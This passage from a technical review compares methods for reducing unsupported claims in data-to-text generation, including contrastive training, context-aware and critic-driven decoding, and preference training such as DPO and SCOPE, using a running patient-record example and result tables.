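When the migraine summary is the negative for the patient record, the age, sex, symptom and diagnosis all differ, so a model can use any of them to separate the texts. Such negatives teach relevance, meaning that the text should be about this patient. The amoxicillin summary has all four details right and would remain very close to the reference, because an extra claim, such as the name of a drug, doesn't make a text look as if it is about someone else. The six-feature rule for House makes this problem worse because it removes the most similar houses and leaves the negatives that are easiest to recognise.

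The positives have the opposite problem, since they can contain unsupported claims. If the reference includes "amoxicillin" without support from the graph, its translation into German and back will include it too. The loss then pulls together two texts that share the same unsupported claim. The cosine terms don't include the graph, although the decoder may attend to it when computing the vectors. Hashem and colleagues acknowledge that their positives contain hallucinations and say they added the control token for this reason.

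FactCC may have risen so much on House because property advertisements share many stock phrases, which are often unsupported, and pushing the advertisements' vectors apart may reduce the influence of these phrases. The published examples offer little support for this explanation, since the trained model mentions stainless steel appliances in both of its House advertisements, while the human-written texts mention them in only one. Alternatively, the new outputs may look more like FactCC's training text. Negatives that differed from the reference by one unsupported claim would test the method's main idea more directly.

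The GenWiki result fits the view that these negatives mainly teach relevance. JointGT already scored far above its own references on GenWiki, so it presumably had less trouble staying on the right subject. One output also suggests a loss of coverage. For the musician Country Dick Montana, the full model gave his real name, dates and occupation but left out his stage name, band and birthplace, all of which are in the reference.

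### The comparison with ChatGPT

Hashem and colleagues counted unsupported facts by prompting ChatGPT to list the facts in 50 House outputs and compare them with the graphs. They computed FactCC and BARTScore on a sample of 1,000 graphs. They also used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) as a rival system, once without examples and once with three noisy references in the prompt.

| System | Unsupported share of output facts | Recall of graph facts | FactCC | BARTScore |
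|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 32.9% | 58.8% | 62.8 | −3.25 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 26.7% | 88.2% | 71.0 | −2.39 |
| ChatGPT, three noisy examples | 34.6% | 64.4% | 73.9 | −3.04 |

So about a third of the facts in the trained model's output were still unsupported. ChatGPT without examples produced fewer unsupported facts and covered much more of the graph. When three noisy examples were added to its prompt, it lost its advantage on unsupported facts and its recall fell by 24 points. This is evidence that unfaithful references can harm a model's output when they appear in a prompt, as well as when they are used for training.

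Hashem and colleagues conclude that their model beats ChatGPT with noisy examples, but the margin is only 1.6 points on 50 outputs, and ChatGPT scores better on both FactCC and BARTScore. The trained model also has lower recall, even for basic facts. It mentioned only 77% of the ten most common types of fact, such as location and number of bedrooms, compared with 86% for ChatGPT with three examples. Some of its other omissions could be sensible, since a buyer doesn't need to know how many pupils attend the nearest school.

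The counts are also unreliable. Hashem and colleagues report that ChatGPT made two or three mistakes per text when identifying which graph facts the text contained, but none when listing statements the graph didn't support. Their printed example, an advertisement for a flat in Elwood, contradicts both counts. ChatGPT lists the street address, the agency's name and address, a nearby park and the nearest school as present in the text, which mentions none of them. It also lists "intercom entry" as unsupported, although the graph includes an intercom, and misses the announcement of an auction on Saturday, which the graph doesn't contain.

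ChatGPT's answers for this text give 14 supported and 6 unsupported facts (30% unsupported). Correcting these mistakes leaves 9 supported and 6 unsupported (40%). If errors of this size are common, a 1.6-point difference between two systems means very little.

The rival is also a model from 2023, much older than the prompted models that Priyanka and colleagues compared with fine-tuned ones.

### Teaching the encoder to tell similar graphs apart

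Contrastive training can also use the input alone. If an encoder gives two different records nearly the same vectors, the decoder has little information for choosing between their facts. Zhao, Zou and Yan (2023), in *Structure-aware Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation with Planning Selection and Similarity Distinction*, therefore added a loss that pushes the encodings of different graphs apart.

For each linearised graph, they average the encoder's final vectors into one vector $r_i$. The negatives are the other graphs in the batch, plus altered copies in which a program replaces each entity with another at a probability of 15%. Each graph is its own positive, so the similarity in the numerator is always 1 and the loss for graph $i$ reduces to

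$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \sum_{j} \exp\left(\frac{\cos(r_i, r_j) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

where the sum includes the graph itself. Nothing is left to pull together, and all the work is in the pushing apart. With the temperature of 0.05 that Zhao and colleagues chose, a graph with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.14 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds less than 0.0001. In contrast to the loss for House, this one concentrates almost entirely on near-duplicates.

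The altered copies should supply those near-duplicates, but many may be identical to the originals. A single triple has two entities, each with a 0.85 chance of staying the same, so the chance that neither changes is $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$. Unless the program discards unchanged copies, most copies of one-triple graphs would contain no difference for the encoder to learn from.

On WebNLG, the full system scored 66.53 BLEU and 47.39 METEOR. Without the contrastive loss, it scored 66.17 and 47.41. The component that chooses the order of the triples and the encoding of the distances between nodes each made a larger difference to BLEU. The altered copies increased the share of input entities mentioned in the output, but this benefit shrank as the batch size grew. Larger batches probably contain more graphs that are similar by chance.

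Entity coverage detects omissions but not additions, and Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people to rate faithfulness. In one example, JointGT generates the claim that the musician Andrew White "now plays for Kaiser Chiefs", although the graph only lists the band as an associated artist. The new system's output correctly describes him as associated with the band. But that system also received the triples in a different order, so we can't tell whether the contrastive method caused the correction.

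In the patient record example, this training could help a model distinguish a patient on antibiotics from one with an inhaler. It would do less to stop the model from writing "amoxicillin", because a model can encode "antibiotics" correctly and still name the drug usually associated with pneumonia.

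## Contrasting two predictions while the text is being generated

A language model that has written "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given" can predict the next word without the patient's record as input. If it still gives "amoxicillin" a high probability, that probably reflects what it learned in training. Some decoding methods therefore run the model twice at each step, with and without the data, and favour words that the data make more likely. They do not change the model's weights.

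### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD). Let $\phi(w \mid y_{<t}, x)$ be the model's score for the word $w$ when it sees the data $x$, and $\phi(w \mid y_{<t})$ its score when the prompt leaves the data out. The next word then comes from

$$P_{\text{CAD}}(w) = \text{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,\phi(w \mid y_{<t}, x) - \alpha\,\phi(w \mid y_{<t})\bigr]$$

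which is the same as

$$P_{\text{CAD}}(w) \propto P(w \mid y_{<t}, x) \left(\frac{P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)}{P(w \mid y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. The table works through one step for the patient record, with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Without the record | With the record | CAD, $\alpha = 0.5$ | CAD, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "antibiotics" | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
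| "amoxicillin" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| All others (unchanged by the record) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

With random sampling, $\alpha = 1$ would cut the chance of naming the wrong drug from 30% to 10%. CAD can also reverse a close decision. If the probabilities with the record were 0.45 for "amoxicillin" and 0.40 for "antibiotics", $\alpha = 1$ would make "antibiotics" about twice as likely as "amoxicillin".

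Shi and colleagues tested CAD on prose, not tables. In one task, they replaced the correct name in each passage with another and had models answer questions from the passage. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On news summaries, CAD raised the model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8.

These are large gains, but LLaMA was a plain pretrained model that often ignored its input. When Kochelka and colleagues gave large current models false triples, the models nearly always repeated them faithfully, so CAD has much less to correct in such models.

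### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, had already used a similar subtraction for summaries. They suspected that a model falls back on common words when it doesn't know how to continue, so their method acts only at uncertain steps. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it:

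$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid y_{<t}, x) \log P(w \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The score for each word is then

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[H_t \geq \tau] \, \log P(w \mid y_{<t})$$

where $\mathbb{1}[H_t \geq \tau]$ is 1 if the entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The second probability comes from a separately trained language model. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the input, which measures how much more likely the input makes the word.

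At a single uncertain step, PMI decoding with $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ ranks words in the same order as CAD if both use the same two predictions. CAD with $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. Full PMI is more extreme than any setting of CAD because it ranks words only by the ratio of the two probabilities, regardless of how likely each word is.

A high weight can damage fluency. Suppose the model gives "Antibiotics", capitalised as in the table cell, a probability of 0.02 with the record and 0.0001 without it. The record makes this form 200 times as likely, but makes the ordinary lower-case form only 2.2 times as likely. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the lower-case form still scores higher, but with $\alpha = 1$ the capitalised form scores higher and appears in the middle of a sentence.

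Van der Poel and colleagues found that subtracting at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference, by 3.13%, compared with 0.977% when they used the threshold. The evidence that the method reduces hallucination is weak. Nobody rated the summaries by hand, and for a fine-tuned BART model, one automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 while another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

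The entropy threshold only roughly separates hallucinated words from supported ones. In both models tested, average entropy was higher at the first word of a hallucination than at supported words (3.11 against 2.39 in the first model, and 4.20 against 3.81 in the second). But the threshold was about 3.6 for both, so in the second model a supported word of average entropy would trigger the subtraction.

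The patient example has the opposite problem. A threshold of 3.6 would leave "amoxicillin" untouched, because the model is choosing mainly between two words and the entropy is too low. Even if 1,000 other words shared the remaining 0.15 of probability equally, the entropy would be only 2.0 with natural logarithms, or 2.9 in bits.

A word that is likely without the data isn't necessarily a bad one, either. In a biography, "born" and "is" need no support from the table. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, built this into a confidence score for table-to-text generation:

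$$C_t(w) = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(w \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $A_t$ measures how much the decoder is drawing on the table, and $P_B$ is the prediction of a language model that isn't given the table. Confidence is low only when both are low, as for an invented profession. To keep $P_B$ from learning facts about particular people, Tian and colleagues reduce the influence of earlier words that came from the table. In the patient summary, that would reduce the effect of "pneumonia" on $P_B$ and make "amoxicillin" harder to predict. But the score requires special training, so a developer can't simply add it to a model that has already been trained.

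### Critic-driven decoding

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, replaced the second prediction with a classifier, the critic. It reads the data and the text so far, including a candidate for the next word, and estimates the probability that they match. If $c$ stands for a match, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) \propto P(c \mid y_{\leq t}, x)\, P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

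The method adds $\lambda \log P(c \mid y_{\leq t}, x)$ to each candidate's log-probability. Suppose the critic gives the text a 0.95 chance of matching the record if it continues with "antibiotics" and 0.10 if it continues with "amoxicillin". With $\lambda = 1$, "antibiotics" goes from 1.8 times as likely as "amoxicillin" to 17 times as likely. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value Lango and Dušek used on WebNLG, it becomes only 3.2 times as likely.

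The critic's correct examples are the beginnings of reference texts, cut off after each word. For the incorrect ones, Lango and Dušek tried five sources:

- a random word in place of the last one
- random words and whole random sentences
- one of the five most likely next words according to BART without fine-tuning
- one of the five most likely next words according to the fine-tuned generator
- the generator's own descriptions, from the point where they depart from the reference

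The generator was a BART-base model fine-tuned on WebNLG. To save time, the critic scored only its five most probable next words. Its influence also increased gradually over the first five words of each text, because it was unreliable on very short beginnings. Five experts then marked errors in 100 outputs per system, without knowing which system had produced them:

| Source of incorrect examples | BLEU | Entailment score | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
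|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.09 | 0.841 | 40% | 25% |
| Random words | 45.48 | 0.855 | 30% | 20% |
| Random words and sentences | 44.90 | 0.868 | 29% | 27% |
| BART without fine-tuning | 45.44 | 0.859 | 29% | 23% |
| Generator, next words | 45.41 | 0.834 | 37% | 26% |
| Generator, full descriptions | 45.59 | 0.839 | 37% | 26% |

The three better critics removed about a quarter of the major hallucinations with almost no change in BLEU. A 10-point difference on 100 texts could be partly chance, but three separately trained critics gave nearly the same result, and the entailment score also improved on the full test set. With beam search, the critic trained on random words and sentences raised the entailment score from 0.852 to 0.898 but lowered BLEU from 47.57 to 46.06.

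As with R2D2, the model's own continuations were worse negative examples than simple substitutions, probably because some of them were correct. For example, one input gives the length of the ship A-Rosa Luna as 125,800 millimetres, and the reference text starts with the ship's engine. The generator started with the length instead, so the critic was trained to treat "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" as an error, even though it matches the data.

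Results were less consistent on OpenDialKG, a set of dialogue replies paired with triples. The critic trained on random words raised the entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796 but lowered BLEU from 11.74 to 9.67. Three of the other four critics lowered the entailment score.

A critic has to judge a sentence before it is finished, when it could still turn out to be faithful or unfaithful. Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, address this with TWEAK, which drafts a possible ending for each candidate in a beam search and uses a verifier to check both the unfinished text and the drafted ending. They trained one verifier on altered facts, including altered relations. It learns, for example, that "Dublin is Ireland's national capital" doesn't follow from a triple that calls Dublin the largest city.

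On WebNLG, this verifier raised T5-large's FactKB score from 31.3 to 33.3 and lowered BLEU from 58.9 to 57.3. With a general entailment model as the verifier, the same generator's FactKB score on GenWiki graphs rose from 14.7 to 29.6, but its BLEU fell from 37.3 to 11.5. Because GenWiki's references are noisy, some drop in BLEU doesn't necessarily mean worse text, but one this large suggests that the outputs also lost content or fluency.

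### What subtraction can't remove from a fine-tuned model

If a model already gives "antibiotics" a probability of 0.99, CAD can hardly raise it. Shi and colleagues saw smaller gains with FLAN-T5, which had been trained on the original version of their question-answering data. The 11-billion-parameter version improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the passages with replaced names, but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original passages.

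Subtraction may even make matters worse if a model has learned from its references to write "amoxicillin" when the record lists only "antibiotics". Suppose that without the record, such a model gives "antibiotics" a probability of 0.30 and "amoxicillin" 0.10, and spreads the rest over many other treatments. With the record, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30. Because the record triples the probability of "amoxicillin", CAD with $\alpha = 1$ raises it further, to about 0.46.

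CAD rewards words that depend on the data, even when the data don't support them. Similarly, a critic trained on references that name amoxicillin without support learns to accept the word. Lango and Dušek acknowledge that noisy training data may make their method less effective. These problems may help explain why Duong and colleagues found that CAD, PMI decoding and critics barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning in data-to-text generation.

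### Newer methods for following the context

Much of the work since then has tried to stop CAD from changing correct answers to wrong ones. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give an example where a model correctly names Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, with or without a passage containing the answer. CAD changes the answer to Richard Harris because subtraction penalises the correct name, which was already likely without the passage.

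Their method compares the two predictions at every step. If they are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage if the model is confident in that one, and contrasts the two if not. Keeping the prediction made without the data would be risky in data-to-text generation, because the model would be guessing the treatment, even when it is confident.

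Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the damage on six models. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes two comparisons instead of one. The first replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the second replaces the passage with an unrelated one. Each comparison has its own weight. The scores below are averages over several question-answering datasets:

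| Decoding | Passage contradicts what the model learned | Passage states the true fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Doubling CAD's weight increased its loss on true passages from 2.1 to 7.7 points. In one case, CAD was asked who played a character and answered with the character's name, "Zooey Rice", although the passage listed Rashida Jones in the role. The equivalent mistake with a table would be copying the wrong cell. True passages are the closer match to most data-to-text work, where the data rarely contradict what the model learned in training.

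**Context-Fidelity Boosting.** Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, raise the scores of words that appear in the input instead of subtracting a second prediction:

$$\tilde{\phi}(w) = \phi(w) + \Delta_t(w) \quad \text{if } w \text{ appears in the input}$$

The simplest version uses the same boost $\delta$ for all these words. A second version sets it between $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ according to $D$, the difference between the model's predictions with and without the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third also multiplies it by $\hat{r}_t(w)$, a measure of the word's relevance based on the model's attention and on similarity of meaning:

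$$\Delta_t(w) = \bigl[\delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\,D\bigr]\,\hat{r}_t(w)$$

In the patient example, a fixed boost of 1 would lower the probability of "amoxicillin" from 0.30 to 0.15 if "antibiotics" were the only likely next word in the record.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summarization and question answering, but not on structured data. Human raters gave the third version 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for CAD. This high rating is hard to reconcile with the results on the questions with replaced names, which made up half of the rated examples. On the full set of these questions, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 32.4% of the time with the third version and 58.5% with CAD. Large boosts also made summaries worse.

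A fixed boost could cause further problems with tables. It helps grammar as well as content when the source is a news article, because the article contains words such as "is" and "the". The patient record contains almost none of these words, so a strong boost could push the model towards listing cell values. If the table included a second patient, a fixed boost would also favour "inhaler" as much as "antibiotics", whichever patient the sentence was about. The relevance measure might help with this, but nobody has tested it on tables.

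All these methods slow generation. CAD needs two predictions per word, and Lee and colleagues' method takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. The simplest version of Context-Fidelity Boosting took 1.4 seconds per news summary, and the third version took 10.4 seconds. The methods also need the model's scores for individual words, which many commercial services don't provide. For example, Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5.2 with and without a passage but couldn't apply any of the contrastive methods to it.

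## Training the model to prefer faithful text

Decoding methods leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions at every word. A developer can instead train the model to give faithful texts a higher probability than unfaithful ones, so that ordinary decoding produces faithful text. Preference training does this by comparing complete texts for the same data. It needs a way to decide which text is better, but it does not need the wrong words to be marked, as the unlikelihood loss does. Preference methods differ mainly in how they decide which text is better.

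### Ranking a model's own candidates

Lan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FactGen*, let a metric decide. They fine-tuned BART on WikiPerson, a dataset of tables about people with about 250,000 training examples. The model then wrote 16 descriptions of each table, using a form of beam search that favours variety. Lan and colleagues ranked the 16 by PARENT, from $y_1$ (best) to $y_{16}$, and added this loss to cross-entropy:

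$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr) \qquad f(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{a}} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The function $f$ is the text's log-probability, adjusted for length. The published definition has an extra minus sign, which would favour the worst candidate. The required gap between two candidates' values of $f$ grows with their difference in rank. On WikiPerson, $a$ was 2 and $\lambda$ was 0.01.

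Suppose the antibiotics sentence ranks directly above the amoxicillin sentence, and each has 12 tokens. If their last words have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the two values of $f$ differ by $\log(0.55/0.30)/144 \approx 0.004$. This difference is less than 0.01, so the pair adds about 0.006 to the loss, and it continues to add to the loss until "antibiotics" is 4.2 times as probable as "amoxicillin". Amounts this small would be negligible next to the cross-entropy loss, and Lan and colleagues gave the ranking loss a weight of 100.

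They also pretrained BART further by having it reconstruct sentences that the rest of a document entails. Two students then compared 100 outputs from each system with those of an ordinary fine-tuned BART. Aug-plan is an earlier method that plans the text around the table's entities.

| System | BLEU | PARENT | More faithful than BART | Less faithful than BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 31.9 | 53.1 | – | – |
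| Aug-plan | 17.1 | 56.8 | 24.5% | 43.0% |
| FactGen | 30.0 | 56.7 | 39.5% | 14.0% |

FactGen and Aug-plan have almost the same PARENT score, but compared with BART, the students rated FactGen more faithful and Aug-plan less faithful. FactGen's higher PARENT score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, especially since PARENT was also used to rank the training candidates. The students' ratings are better evidence, and the students agreed reasonably well on faithfulness (an alpha of 0.65).

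Lan and colleagues tested the ranking loss by itself only on news summaries, with FactCC as the ranker. The FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 37.4. Of two metrics not used for ranking, one rose from 37.8 to 40.3 and the other fell from 46.3 to 45.6, so most of the measured gain was in the metric used in training.

The training didn't remove all unsupported content from the table descriptions either. For Walter William Skeat, BART added a merchant father and a professorship that weren't in the table. FactGen left these out but, like BART, called him a classical scholar, although the table gives no occupation.

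In *A Table-to-Text Framework with Heterogeneous Multidominance Attention...*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a ranking loss to help a model choose among its own drafts. The model writes a description, adds it to the input and writes another. After each draft, it computes the similarity between its representations of the table and the text, and stops when the similarity falls. The second draft was usually best on ToTTo and the third on E2E.

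However, the ranking loss trains this similarity to follow BLEU, so the model stops when its text most resembles a likely reference. On a selection of ToTTo tables, the loss raised BLEU from 19.3 to 22.6. Volunteers also preferred the full system's coverage and relevance, but nobody counted unsupported statements. Chen and colleagues list the reliance on BLEU as a limitation.

### The DPO loss

Ranking losses need a margin, a weight and a second loss to keep the text fluent. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative that compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before the training. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, includes a short derivation of DPO.

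It starts from a goal. The model $p$ should write texts with a high reward $r(x, y)$ but stay close to the starting model $p_0$:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

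where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last step is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. It sets the probability that someone prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ to $\sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts, so it cancels. Putting the trained model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

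$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Nobody has to measure a reward, because the two probabilities stand in for it.

In the patient example, the two sentences differ only in the last word, so everything else cancels. The table gives the loss with $\beta = 0.1$, a common value, at three invented stages:

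| Stage | "antibiotics" | "amoxicillin" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Training works | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.591 |
| Both words lose probability | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.608 |

The loss always starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ because the model and its copy are identical at first. In the second row, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times [\log(0.80/0.55) - \log(0.05/0.30)] \approx 0.22$, and the loss is 0.591.

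The third row shows a weakness of the method. The probability of "antibiotics" has fallen to a fifth of its original value, and 88% of the probability has gone to other words. The loss is still lower than at the start because it depends only on the gap between the two texts.

### SCOPE: rejected texts from a mixture of two models

Duong and colleagues needed pairs for DPO but had no human ratings. Their method, SCOPE, uses the reference as the preferred text and generates an unfaithful text to go with it:

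1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the dataset with cross-entropy. This gives $p_0$.
2. For each input in the other half, generate a text with a mixture of $p_0$ and the original pretrained model, $p_{\text{LM}}$, which isn't given the data.
3. Train $p_0$ with DPO on the second half, with the references as preferred texts and the mixtures as rejected ones.

Half the data was usually enough for the first step. On ToTTo, Llama 2 7B reached an entailment score of 45.6 with half the data and 46.0 with all of it. The gap was larger on E2E, where it scored 80.9 with half and 87.4 with all.

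In the second step, the program makes a random choice before each token. With probability $\alpha$, the mixing rate, it draws the token from the model that can't see the data:

$$y_t^- \sim \begin{cases} p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ p_0(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}, x) & \text{with probability } 1 - \alpha \end{cases}$$

Both models condition on all the words written so far, which keeps the text fairly fluent. In the earlier context-aware decoding example, "amoxicillin" had a probability of 0.30 with the record and 0.60 without it, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixture generates it 45% of the time. Swapping names within a table can't produce this error.

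One ToTTo table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from 1 December 1874. At a mixing rate of 0.1, the generated text is correct except for a claim that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. In the text generated at 0.5, he is the 7th governor, takes office in 1974 and has also served in Congress. The text generated at 0.8 is about a Japanese amateur astronomer instead.

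The effect of training depends heavily on this rate:

- **Too low.** The rejected texts are close to what the model would write anyway, and many are probably faithful. The model can't make them less likely without also making the references less likely. Both lose probability, as in the third row of the DPO table, and the model starts to repeat itself.
- **From 0.4 to 0.6.** The references keep their probability while the rejected texts lose theirs gradually. This range gave the best results.
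- **Too high.** The rejected texts have so little to do with the data that the model can tell them apart at once. It learns almost nothing, and its scores return to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

The failure at low rates fits the results of R2D2 and critic-driven decoding, where a model's own continuations also made poor negative examples. But even at a rate of 0.5, the Chamberlain text has several gross errors. Such a pair does little to train the model to distinguish a supported word from a plausible unsupported one.

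Duong and colleagues also varied $\beta$ on ToTTo. The entailment score on the validation set was 49.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ but 45.8 with $\beta = 5$, about the same as with fine-tuning alone, because a high $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. Another preference loss, ORPO, scored 49.3, compared with 49.9 for DPO. DPO scored between 49.2 and 50.6 in different tests with what seem to be the same settings, so a 0.6-point difference means little. The improvement doesn't appear to depend on DPO in particular.

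*TrueBrief* (2026) describes a similar design for summaries, in which the rejected texts are artificially hallucinated. It also includes versions of DPO that pair each preferred text with several rejected ones.

### SCOPE against decoding methods and CLIFF

Duong and colleagues compared SCOPE with the three decoding methods (CAD, PMI decoding and critics) and with CLIFF, the contrastive method for summaries that also inspired Hashem and colleagues. CLIFF's positive examples are the reference and a version of it translated into another language and back. To make negative examples, it either replaces names in the reference or masks part of it and has a language model fill the gap. It then trains the model to separate the positives from the negatives.

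Lan and colleagues' annotators rated CLIFF's news summaries more factual than BART's in 24.5% of cases and less factual in 17%. CLIFF also copied slightly more of its words from the article, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

The table gives the entailment scores for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 46.4 | 92.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| CAD | 46.3 | 92.7 | 39.7 | 79.6 |
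| PMI decoding | 46.4 | 92.7 | 39.2 | 79.5 |
| Critic | 46.2 | 92.7 | 39.1 | 79.5 |
| CLIFF | 46.7 | 92.6 | 39.7 | 79.9 |
| SCOPE | 51.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 83.4 |

SCOPE improved on fine-tuning by 2 to 5.5 points, while none of the other methods gained more than 0.6.

The decoding methods had so little effect partly because they were applied at very low strength. For CAD on ToTTo, the strength with the best validation score was 0.01. In the patient example, that changes the odds of "antibiotics" over "amoxicillin" from 1.83 to 1.86. GPT-4 rated 82% to 99% of the pairs as ties when it compared the outputs with those of plain fine-tuning. Stronger settings apparently scored no better, so the comparison is fair, but it mostly shows that no setting was useful. On summaries of medical articles, where the chosen strength was 0.4, CAD raised a measure of consistency with the source from 46.9 to 52.7.

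CLIFF changed the output, but on ToTTo, GPT-4 preferred its text only slightly more often than the fine-tuned model's (14.6% of cases versus 13.1%). Duong and colleagues had to rewrite CLIFF for decoder-only models, so these results may not show the method at its best.

The entailment score also penalises omissions, so a model can raise it just by covering more of the data. SCOPE seems to do this. Its PARENT recall, which measures coverage, rose from 80.6 to 86.1 on ToTTo and from 79.2 to 86.0 on WebNLG. In one WebNLG example, SCOPE mentions that *Expect a Miracle* is a compilation album, a fact the fine-tuned model leaves out.

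Direct comparisons are better evidence on unsupported content, because the instructions for GPT-4 explicitly ruled out additions:

| Dataset | SCOPE more faithful | Tie | Fine-tuning more faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 35.0% | 47.3% | 17.7% |
| E2E | 11.0% | 84.8% | 4.2% |
| FeTaQA | 30.0% | 45.5% | 24.5% |
| WebNLG | 29.9% | 55.9% | 14.2% |

Five people also judged 125 pairs of ToTTo outputs, 25 different pairs each. They preferred SCOPE in 50 pairs (40.0%) and the fine-tuned model in 19 (15.2%), and called the rest (44.8%) ties. The difference between SCOPE and the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be due to chance, although only one person judged each pair.

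If both texts had an error, the annotators had to call a tie, however many errors each had. A win for SCOPE therefore means that its text was faithful and the fine-tuned model's was not. If $u$ is the unknown share of pairs in which both texts were unfaithful, the fine-tuned model was unfaithful in $40.0\% + u$ of cases and SCOPE in $15.2\% + u$. SCOPE's error rate is about 25 percentage points lower whatever $u$ is, but it could be anywhere from 15% to 60%.

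The published examples suggest that SCOPE avoids adding details that are missing from the data. One table gives only a party, a candidate and a percentage. The fine-tuned model wrote that Ranil Wickremesinghe *won* the presidential election with 48.43% of the vote, while SCOPE wrote that he received 48.43%. For a restaurant with no price listed, the fine-tuned model added one and SCOPE didn't. Duong and colleagues chose these examples from cases where SCOPE beat the fine-tuned model, so the examples don't show how often SCOPE avoids such errors.

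### Where SCOPE did worse

SCOPE usually lowered BLEU. With Llama 2 7B, it fell from 41.8 to 38.7 on E2E and from 39.7 to 39.0 on FeTaQA, and hardly changed on WebNLG. The largest drop was on FeTaQA with the 13B model, from 40.7 to 36.8. ToTTo isn't included because its test references aren't public. Part of the drop comes from SCOPE staying closer to the wording of the data. For a restaurant listed at "less than £20", the fine-tuned model wrote "low price range" and SCOPE gave the figure. The figure is more precise, but staying close to the data also produces stiff sentences, such as one that uses the database label "Nord (Year of No Light album)" as a name.

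The results were also less consistent with other models. Duong and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. By the p-values they list, SCOPE's entailment score was significantly higher in seven of the twelve cases, not significantly different in four, and significantly lower in one, Llama 2 13B on E2E, where it fell from 93.4 to 91.6. All three models improved clearly on ToTTo, but Mistral 7B's gains on the other three datasets could be due to chance.

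SCOPE may also be less useful for general-purpose models. When Duong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a broad set of instructions instead of one dataset, SCOPE raised its ToTTo score by only 1.9 points, from 35.9 to 37.8.

### MuCAL: letting a trained scorer choose

In *MuCAL*, Song and Gardent (2025) built preference pairs from texts that language models had already written, and trained a scorer to choose between them. They used contrastive training first for the scorer and then, through DPO, for the generator.

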